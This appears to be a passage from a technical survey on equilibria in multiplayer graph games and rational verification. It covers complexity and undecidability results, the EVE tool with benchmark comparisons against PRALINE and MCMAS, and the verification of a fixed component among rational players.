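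In *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026) consider games where each player has finitely many payoffs and may rank them in any way, even in a cycle. A single Prover is enough because it announces every player's payoff before building the play and cannot adjust it afterwards. When Challenger deviates on behalf of a player, the Prover announces new payoffs, and that player must not prefer their new payoff to the previous one. If Challenger eventually stops deviating, the Prover wins by delivering the last payoffs announced. If Challenger deviates forever on behalf of a single player, the Prover wins as long as that player does not end up with a payoff they prefer to the announced one. If more than one player deviates infinitely often, the Prover wins, since no single player is responsible.

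Bruyère and colleagues prove that constrained existence is EXPTIME-complete in these games for both subgame-perfect and Nash equilibria. The problem is harder than in parity games, where it is NP-complete, because each payoff has its own automaton and tracking them all multiplies their numbers of states. If the number of payoffs per player is fixed, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete for Nash equilibria but stays EXPTIME-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria, even with three payoffs per player.

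### Coalitions

Brice also studies coalitions, using strong secure equilibrium, in which no coalition can harm another player without harming one of its own members. In the file-sharing game, the equilibrium where player 0 only downloads and player 1 alternates is not strongly secure. Player 1 fails to reach its goal in any case, so it can stop uploading and make player 0 fail without harming itself.

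For strong secure equilibria, the outcome characterisation needs two changes. More than one player may leave the planned play, and a deviation counts even if it brings no gain, as long as it does harm. Brice uses a zero-sum game called the deviator game, in which one side proposes moves and the other accepts them or deviates. Each position records everyone who has deviated so far. The proposer must ensure that either some deviator ends up worse off than planned or no other player does. Tracking only the actual deviators is enough, because if a larger coalition could do harm without making any member worse off, the deviators in it could do the same on their own. Constrained existence for these equilibria is PSPACE-complete in parity games, and EXPTIME-complete in win-or-lose games where parity automata describe the goals.

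### Where no algorithm exists

For some goals, no algorithm can decide constrained existence. The proofs often encode a two-counter machine, a program that can add 1 to or subtract 1 from either of two counters and test whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it halts.

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* gives a version for goals that count visits. The first counter is the number of visits to a vertex set S₁ minus the number of visits to another set T₁. Player B moves the token through the program and wants it to reach the halting instruction. Player A₁ wants the numbers of visits to S₁ and T₁ to be finite and equal, and player A₂ has the same goal for the second counter.

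When the program tests the first counter, B declares whether it is zero, and A₁ may then leave the simulation. If B declares that it is not zero, A₁ can end the play immediately and wins if the two numbers are equal. If B declares that it is zero, A₁ can leave only by adding visits to one of the sets and wins if the numbers were different. So A₁ has a profitable deviation exactly when B lies. An equilibrium in which B wins and both A players lose exists exactly when the program halts.

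Brice proves, also with two-counter machines, that constrained existence is undecidable in energy games. An exhaustive search will eventually find a suitable Nash equilibrium if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. The problem is also undecidable for subgame-perfect equilibria, and it is not known whether an exhaustive search would succeed there. There can be no computable limit on how much memory the players need, because an algorithm could then decide the problem by checking every strategy within that limit.

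When payoffs are discounted sums, deciding whether some equilibrium gives a player exactly a target payoff requires, in some games, answering an open question in number theory. Given a discount factor, two numbers a and b, and a target t, is there an infinite sequence of a's and b's whose discounted sum is exactly t? No known algorithm always answers this. Suppose one player always receives 0 and chooses in each round whether another player receives a or b. Every strategy is then an equilibrium, so some equilibrium gives the other player exactly t if and only if such a sequence exists.

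Chance also makes the problem undecidable. Ummels and Wojtczak proved this for turn-based games with random moves and reachability or Büchi goals, whether or not the players randomise. They also proved it for mean-payoff games without random moves if the players may randomise, although the problem is NP-complete if they may not. The suspect game does not help here because it requires each combination of actions to lead to a single vertex.

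Brice restores decidability by changing the players' attitude to risk. A lottery that loses 100 euros with probability 99/100 and wins 10,000 with probability 1/100 has an expected value of 1 euro, but an extreme pessimist treats it as a loss of 100 and an extreme optimist as a gain of 10,000. Brice uses pessimists to model systems that must never fail, such as dams, and optimists to model hackers who can try as often as they like. With rewards at final vertices, constrained existence is NP-complete when every player is either an extreme pessimist or an extreme optimist, and P-complete when all are optimists.

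## Verifying what a system does in equilibrium

A designer can find out who wins by searching for equilibria with given payoffs, but often wants to know something else, such as whether two robots ever collide or whether a server keeps answering requests. The standard tool for this is model checking, which dates from the early 1980s and which industry now uses widely. A model checker takes a finite graph of the system's states and a property in temporal logic, and determines whether the property holds on every run. If the property fails, most model checkers return a run that violates it.

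Model checking covers every run that the rules permit, including runs that no participant would choose. Wooldridge and colleagues give the example of eBay, where auctions end at a fixed time and many bidders wait until the last moment to bid, a practice called sniping. A model of the rules alone contains runs with and without sniping and provides no basis for expecting either. Wooldridge and colleagues therefore propose rational verification, which adds each participant's preferences to the input and checks which properties hold on the runs that equilibria produce.

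### E-Nash, A-Nash and non-emptiness

Rational verification has three basic questions about a system and a property φ:

- E-Nash: does φ hold on the outcome of some Nash equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does φ hold on the outcome of every Nash equilibrium?
- Non-emptiness: does the system have a Nash equilibrium at all?

In the a-b-c graph, where both players win if the token visits b infinitely often, the equilibrium outcomes are the play that stays at a forever and every play that eventually stays at b forever. The table compares the questions for three properties.

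| Property | Some run | Every run | Some equilibrium (E-Nash) | Every equilibrium (A-Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token eventually reaches b | yes | no | yes | no |
| The token never reaches c | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The token eventually reaches c | yes | no | no | no |

Model checking gives the same answers for all three properties, but the answers differ in equilibrium. The rules let player 2 move the token to c, but doing so during play would forfeit a win.

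The answer to A-Nash for φ is "yes" exactly when the answer to E-Nash for "not φ" is "no". Non-emptiness is E-Nash with a property that always holds. E-Nash can also be turned into non-emptiness by adding two players who play Matching Pennies in the first round. One wins if φ holds or the coins match, and the other wins if φ holds or the coins differ. If φ fails, whoever loses the coin game could win by turning their coin over, so the new game has an equilibrium exactly when the old one has an equilibrium that satisfies φ.

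Wooldridge and colleagues call this kind of analysis "equilibrium checking", although that sounds like the profile check, which they call IS-NE. Other papers use "rational verification" for the constrained existence problem from the previous section, which uses bounds on payoffs instead of a formula.

### Why these questions are harder than the profile check

Wooldridge and colleagues compare the difficulty of these questions in iterated Boolean games, where each player controls some true-or-false variables and all players set theirs simultaneously in every round. Each player has an LTL goal for the resulting infinite sequence, and strategies are finite-state machines. Checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, while E-Nash, A-Nash and non-emptiness are 2EXPTIME-complete, even for goals of a very simple form.

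The gap arises because the profile check is given the opponents' strategies. Suppose player 1 controls g, player 2 controls r, and player 1's goal is g ↔ F r, which holds if g is true in the first round exactly when r is true at some time. If player 2's machine is part of the input, an algorithm can check whether it ever makes r true after each choice of g, and so find player 1's best move. Against an unknown opponent, player 1 has no strategy that always works, because player 2 can wait to see g, then make r true if g was false and keep r false otherwise.

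E-Nash is at least as hard as deciding whether a player can enforce a formula against every opponent. Suppose player 2's goal is the negation of g ↔ F r and player 1's goal always holds. In any equilibrium that satisfies g ↔ F r, player 2 loses and cannot win by switching strategies, so player 1's strategy must enforce the formula against everything player 2 could do. No such strategy exists, so the answer to E-Nash is no. The same construction works for any other formula. Deciding whether a player can enforce a formula is called LTL synthesis, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that it is 2EXPTIME-complete.

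An algorithm searching for a single path can guess that r will become true later and verify the guess along the way. A strategy can't rely on guesses, because each move must be chosen before the rest of the play is known. It must keep track of every possibility that is still open. The number of possibilities may be exponential in the length of the formula, and the number of combinations of them may be exponential in the number of possibilities.

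### How EVE answers them

EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, answers all three questions for systems written in a simplified form of Reactive Modules, the language that EAGLE uses. The steps below apply the algorithm in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* to a game from the previous section. If all three players contribute, the token goes to success, which player 3 wants. Otherwise it goes to failure, and player 3 sends it from there to x, which player 1 wants, or to y, which player 2 wants.

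1. EVE turns each goal into a parity condition. It builds an automaton that reads the play and outputs the colours. The automata run alongside the system, which changes neither the players' strategies nor the equilibria. In the example, it is enough to colour the vertices. For player 1, x has colour 0 and every other vertex has colour 1.
2. For each player, EVE solves a two-player parity game in which all the others jointly choose their actions and this player replies. The solution gives the states from which the others have a punishing strategy. The others can stop player 1 everywhere except at x, because player 3 can choose y, and they can stop player 2 everywhere except at y.
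3. EVE guesses which players win. Suppose it guesses that only player 3 does.
4. EVE deletes the states from which the others cannot stop some loser. It also deletes every combination of actions that would let a loser reach such a state by changing their own action alone. This removes x and y. The combination in which all three contribute remains, because a player who abstains instead only moves the token to failure, where the others can still stop that player.
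5. EVE searches what is left for a path on which all the guessed winners reach their goals. The path to success qualifies, so the game has an equilibrium. If no path qualifies, EVE tries another set of winners.

To answer E-Nash, EVE also requires the path to satisfy φ. To answer A-Nash, it searches for an equilibrium that violates φ. When EVE finds a path, it can construct the strategies by combining the path with the punishing strategies from step 2. The running time is polynomial in the number of system states, exponential in the number of players and doubly exponential in the length of the goals, which matches the known lower bound.

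Success is an equilibrium outcome here because EVE's machines read everyone's actions, so player 3 knows whom to punish. The previous section showed that this outcome disappears if the players see only the token's position. This is a problem for verification because bisimilar models, which can match each other's behaviour step by step and satisfy the same temporal formulas, can then have different equilibria. Suppose a modeller splits failure into two vertices with the same labels and arrows, one for the case where player 1 abstained and one for the other cases. The new model is bisimilar to the original, but players who see only the token's position would know whom to punish only in the new model. With EVE's kind of strategy, bisimilar systems always have the same equilibria, so one can simplify a model before checking it without changing the answer.

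### Robots and protocols

One demonstration of EVE uses a grid world. Two robots start at opposite corners of a square grid with obstacles and must move one cell at every step. Each robot's goal is to reach the other's starting corner. The designer wants an equilibrium in which the robots never occupy the same cell, and whether one exists depends on the obstacles. In one 4 × 4 layout, only one robot has a pair of cells where it can move back and forth out of the other's way, and the robots cannot both reach their target corners safely. In another layout, both robots have such a pair, and a safe equilibrium exists.

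Avoiding collisions is not one of the robots' goals, so any run on which both reach their corners is an equilibrium outcome, even if they collide along the way. If the answer to E-Nash is yes, a designer can recommend safe strategies that neither robot has a reason to abandon. A-Nash would still fail in the same layout, because the robots collide in some equilibria.

On grids from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10, with five random layouts of each size, the average time for E-Nash was 1.6 seconds for 4 × 4, 22.5 seconds for 5 × 5 and 48.9 seconds for 7 × 7. The jump from 4 × 4 to 5 × 5 occurs because a fifth row and column require a third bit for each coordinate, which lengthens the formula for "never in the same cell". Most of the time goes into translating formulas and building the parity game, and solving the game is comparatively quick.

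The developers also compared EVE with two other tools on two protocols. PRALINE finds equilibria using the suspect game, and MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems. In the gossip protocol, servers that hold copies of the same data switch between answering clients and exchanging updates, and each server wants to exchange updates infinitely often. In the voting protocol, players queue for access to a data item and the others vote on each request. The table gives times in seconds, with a two-hour limit.

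| Protocol | Question | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip, 3 servers, 8 states | E-Nash | 0.43 | 26.74 | 0.06 |
| Gossip, 4 servers, 16 states | E-Nash | 3.51 | 547.97 | 3,257.56 |
| Gossip, 7 servers, 128 states | non-emptiness | 203.05 | 5,156.48 | over the limit |
| Gossip, 8 servers, 256 states | non-emptiness | 4,697.49 | over the limit | over the limit |
| Voting, 5 players, 6 states | E-Nash | 2.66 | 1,546.90 | 6,590.53 |
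| Voting, 8 players, 9 states | E-Nash | 485.99 | over the limit | over the limit |

EVE was faster on all but the smallest systems, but the E-Nash rows exaggerate its lead. The other tools don't support the E-Nash question directly, so the developers had to add the two Matching Pennies players to those tools' input games. The non-emptiness rows are a fairer comparison, but even there EVE took more than an hour on a system with 256 states. Ordinary model checkers routinely handle far larger systems.

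These experiments also show that one should compare an equilibrium result with the result for all runs. In every equilibrium of the gossip protocol, some server answers clients infinitely often, but this is true of every run, because servers that exchange updates must go back to answering clients at the next step. Equilibrium is needed to guarantee that each server exchanges updates infinitely often, since the rules allow a server never to do so.

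For the voting protocol, *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* lists the property that every player's request succeeds infinitely often in all equilibria. This should fail under the rules the paper describes, because the last player in the queue always gets access, whatever the votes. With two players, player 2 can refuse every request from player 1 and still reach its own goal. Player 1 cannot prevent this, so it is an equilibrium.

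Another experiment used two bisimilar systems with three players. One player wants p to become true, one wants q to, and the third wants neither to. In one system, there is no equilibrium if players see only the states. PRALINE and MCMAS found none, whereas EVE found one at every size tested, up to 50 states. In the other system, MCMAS found an equilibrium with 6 and 9 states but reported that there was none with 12, where EVE and PRALINE both found one. MCMAS missed it because it considers only memoryless strategies, and an equilibrium in the larger system requires memory.

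### Writing equilibrium as a formula

MCMAS finds equilibria in a different way from EVE. It checks formulas of strategy logic, a temporal logic that has names for strategies and can say that some or every strategy has a given effect. If γᵢ is player i's goal, E-Nash for a property φ becomes a single formula:

there are strategies x₁, …, xₙ such that φ holds and, for every player i, if some strategy y in place of xᵢ would make γᵢ true, then γᵢ is already true.

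The part after "for every player i" tests for a profitable deviation. This approach needs no special algorithm for equilibria, and a designer can ask for a different kind of equilibrium by changing the formula. However, Wooldridge and colleagues point out that strategy logic is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether some system satisfies it. Checking a formula on a given finite game is decidable, but the computation required grows steeply each time the formula alternates between "some strategy" and "every strategy". Julian Gutierrez, Paul Harrenstein and Wooldridge proposed a more limited logic in 2014, with an operator [NE] that means "on all Nash equilibrium runs".

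### Systems with chance

PRISM-games extends PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. It first supported turn-based games with random moves, for which it can construct strategies and check long-run averages and ratios of rewards. Since version 3, released in 2020, it can also look for equilibria in games where players move simultaneously. It works backwards from the end of the game and solves a small payoff table at each state. When a table has several equilibria, it selects one with the highest total payoff. In Aumann's game, for example, it would select (B, B), with a total of 18, over (A, A), with 14. For goals without a time limit, it approximates the solution and returns an ε-equilibrium.

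PRISM-games therefore determines how well the players can do in a good equilibrium, which is closer to E-Nash than to A-Nash. Even E-Nash is undecidable for probabilistic systems in general. In 2024 David Hyland and co-authors proved this for concurrent games with chance where each player wants to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL goal.

### Simpler goals

Without chance, the main cost comes from LTL goals, so one remedy is to restrict them. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, consider mean-payoff goals and goals in a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for general reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) formula has the form

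(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₖ),

where GF means "infinitely often" and the p's and q's contain no temporal operators. An example is "if the network is up infinitely often, the server answers infinitely often". The table gives the complexity of E-Nash.

| Players' goals | Property to verify | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
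| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |

An LTL property adds much less computation than an LTL goal because the property only has to hold on one path, as in model checking. A goal also matters after its player deviates, when the other players need a strategy to stop that player from achieving it. With GR(1) goals, an algorithm only has to record which p's and q's keep recurring, so it avoids the large automata of EVE's first step. A property like "the robots never collide" doesn't have the GR(1) form, but a modeller can add a variable that becomes true at the first collision and stays true, and then require it to be false infinitely often.

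A second remedy is to describe preferences with automata from the start, as Bruyère and Raskin do. Their algorithm for finding an equilibrium took time doubly exponential in the number of players. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* that the problem is only PSPACE-complete, even if the outcome must also satisfy an LTL formula.

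One method uses an alternating automaton, which can split into several copies while reading a play and accepts only if all the copies do. One copy for each player checks that the other players can prevent a profitable deviation. At the others' vertices this copy guesses a move, and at the player's own vertices it splits to cover every move the player could make. It then compares each resulting play with the one it is reading. All the copies read the same play, so no Prover can adjust it after a deviation. The automaton has polynomial size, and polynomial memory is enough to decide whether it accepts at least one play.

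The result is consistent with the 2EXPTIME bound for LTL goals because the preferences in these games are given as deterministic automata. LTL goals would first have to be converted into such automata, which may be doubly exponential in size.

### Verifying one component

The questions so far treat every part of the system as a player who chooses a strategy, but often a designer has already written one component and wants to know how it will perform among others that pursue their own goals. Brice compares a hospital lift with a self-driving car. The lift should reach every requested floor whatever its users do, even if a child keeps pressing the same button, so its designer should treat the users as an adversary. The car must never kill anyone and should reach its destination if possible. If its designer assumed that all other drivers were out to kill its passenger, the car would have to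 stay in the garage, so it is better to assume that they have their own destinations.

Brice calls the fixed component Leader. A profile is a Leader-fixed equilibrium if no player other than Leader has a profitable deviation. Leader's strategy is fixed, so it need not be a best response. Verification means checking whether Leader's payoff exceeds a threshold t in every Leader-fixed equilibrium.

We can answer this question by building the same kind of product as in the profile check, but fixing only Leader's machine and letting all the other players move freely. The equilibria of the product game correspond to the Leader-fixed equilibria of the original game, so we need to check whether every equilibrium of this ordinary game gives one player more than t.

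If Leader's machine leaves some choices open, the construction adds a player called Demon, who makes those choices and always gets a payoff of 0. Demon never has a reason to deviate, so every way of resolving the choices appears in some profile. The answer is "yes" only if every strategy the machine allows is good enough.

Suppose Leader is player 2 in the a-b-c game with payoffs 0 and 1, and its machine always stays at b. In the product, only player 1 has a choice, and every equilibrium takes the token to b, so Leader gets 1. The original game also had an equilibrium that stays at a, but it relied on player 2's threat to leave b, which this machine never does. If the machine may either stay at b or leave, Demon can choose to leave. Player 1 then gets 0 whatever it does, so staying at a is an equilibrium in which Leader gets 0, and the component fails for any threshold of 0 or more.

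The component fails exactly when some equilibrium of the product gives Leader at most t, so the complexity follows from the results on constrained existence. The problem is coNP-complete for parity and mean-payoff goals, with either Nash or subgame-perfect equilibria, and undecidable for energy goals. For quantitative reachability, Brice and colleagues report that the problem is coNP-complete with Nash equilibria and PSPACE-complete with subgame-perfect ones. In Bruyère and Raskin's games, Bruyère and colleagues find it PSPACE-complete, whether the question concerns some or all Nash equilibria among the other players.

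### When there is no equilibrium to check

The claim "every equilibrium satisfies the property" is also true if there are no equilibria, so a component can pass verification because the other players have no stable way to respond to it. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos.

The previous section's game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass, has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. If we add a player, Leader, who owns no vertices and always gets 0, the game still has none. The claim that Leader gets more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium is then vacuously true, because there are no equilibria to check.

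Brice's repair requires the property to hold against responses that are as close to equilibrium as possible. An ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. Every mean-payoff game has a smallest ε for which such profiles exist, and Leader's payoff must exceed the threshold t in every such profile for that ε.

The smallest ε for which the stop-or-pass game has an ε-equilibrium is 1. Each deviation in the argument that ruled out an exact equilibrium gains the deviator 1, so the same argument rules out every smaller ε. Both players always stopping is an ε-equilibrium when ε = 1. Leader gets 0 in that profile, so the component now fails, as it should.

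For mean-payoff games with subgame-perfect equilibria, the repaired problem is P^NP-complete. P^NP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems, where each query can depend on the answers to earlier ones. An algorithm for the repaired problem finds the smallest ε by binary search, using the solver at each step to check whether an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. The search takes polynomially many steps because the smallest ε has polynomially many digits. A final query determines whether Leader gets t or less in some ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium for that ε.

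To prove hardness, Brice constructs games in which the smallest ε encodes the solution of a logical formula. The players choose truth values for the variables x₁, …, xₙ, and making xᵢ true adds 1/2ⁱ to one player's gain from deviating. An assignment that makes only x₂ and x₃ true therefore needs ε = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The smallest ε corresponds to the satisfying assignment that comes first when assignments are ordered as binary numbers. Deciding whether that assignment makes the last variable true is known to be P^NP-complete.

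For the other kinds of goal that Brice studies, and for Nash equilibria in mean-payoff games, an equilibrium always exists, so the repair changes nothing. Concurrent games may have no equilibrium, in which case EVE returns "yes" for A-Nash. Checking non-emptiness first reveals the problem but not what to expect of such a system. Brice's repair would not help much if players have win-or-lose goals and do not randomise. Every gain from deviating is then 0 or 1, so if there is no equilibrium, the smallest ε is 1 and every profile is an ε-equilibrium. Verification then reduces to ordinary model checking of whether the property holds on every run.

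Vacuous success also matters when the task is to design Leader's strategy rather than check it. Bruyère and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether Leader has a strategy that guarantees a given result in every equilibrium of the other players, even if there is only one other player. In their proof, no play can meet Leader's requirement, so a strategy succeeds only if it leaves the other player without a best response.

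Leader spells out an infinite sequence of letters. At any letter, the other player can leave to one of two branches, where Leader must write out the rest of the sequence in one of two codes. The other player's preferences are arranged so that, if the two codes give the same infinite text, wherever that player leaves, another place would have been better. If the texts differ, or if Leader writes something inconsistent, some choice is best. Leader can therefore succeed exactly when some sequence reads the same in both codes, and no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of codes. The proof does not cover the version of the problem that excludes strategies that succeed only vacuously. If Leader only needs to get the result in some equilibrium, the design problem is PSPACE-complete.

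### Is Nash equilibrium the right standard?

Rational verification still checks a specification φ for the whole system, but it changes the set of runs on which φ has to hold. Wooldridge and colleagues argue that the usual notion of correctness does not fit a system whose parts have different owners, because there is no single specification for the whole, and each part behaves correctly if it pursues its own goal rationally. The claim that there is no single specification goes too far as a description of their method, since φ is one.

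*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* calls it "a legitimate question" why correct behaviour should mean Nash equilibrium in particular. Some runs are outcomes of a Nash equilibrium but not of any subgame-perfect or strong equilibrium, so a stricter standard would count fewer runs as correct. The paper treats Nash equilibrium as a natural starting point and suggests that similar methods may work for the stricter notions. It also describes rational verification as a complement to model checking, useful where requiring a property on every run would be too strong.

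A stricter notion of equilibrium leaves fewer equilibria, so it can turn a "yes" to E-Nash into a "no" and a "no" to A-Nash into a "yes". In the a-b-c game, A-Nash fails for "the token eventually reaches b" only because of player 2's non-credible threat, and the property holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Brice and colleagues consider subgame-perfect equilibrium better suited to games played over time because it excludes such threats, and Bruyère and colleagues name it as perhaps the most natural next step for their own work. Using Nash equilibrium for A-Nash is therefore cautious with regard to threats, but a "yes" to E-Nash may depend on a threat that nobody would carry out.

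Even the strictest test of this kind depends on having identified the players' goals correctly. Brice and colleagues argue that goals are often easier to identify than behaviour. Nobody can write down a full model of a human driver, for example, but most drivers want to arrive safely. A property that holds in every equilibrium may still fail if one participant makes a mistake or wants something else. In the a-b-c game, the token never reaches c in equilibrium, but a faulty player 2 could move it there from b. If such a failure would be serious, as with the hospital lift, it is safer to require the property on every run.

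If the answer to A-Nash is no, a designer can sometimes change the game. Wooldridge and colleagues describe taxes that make undesirable equilibria unattractive or create an equilibrium where there was none. A central authority can also reveal information that changes the players' beliefs and therefore their choice of strategies. The designer has to repeat the verification after any such change, since the new game may have bad equilibria that the old one did not.
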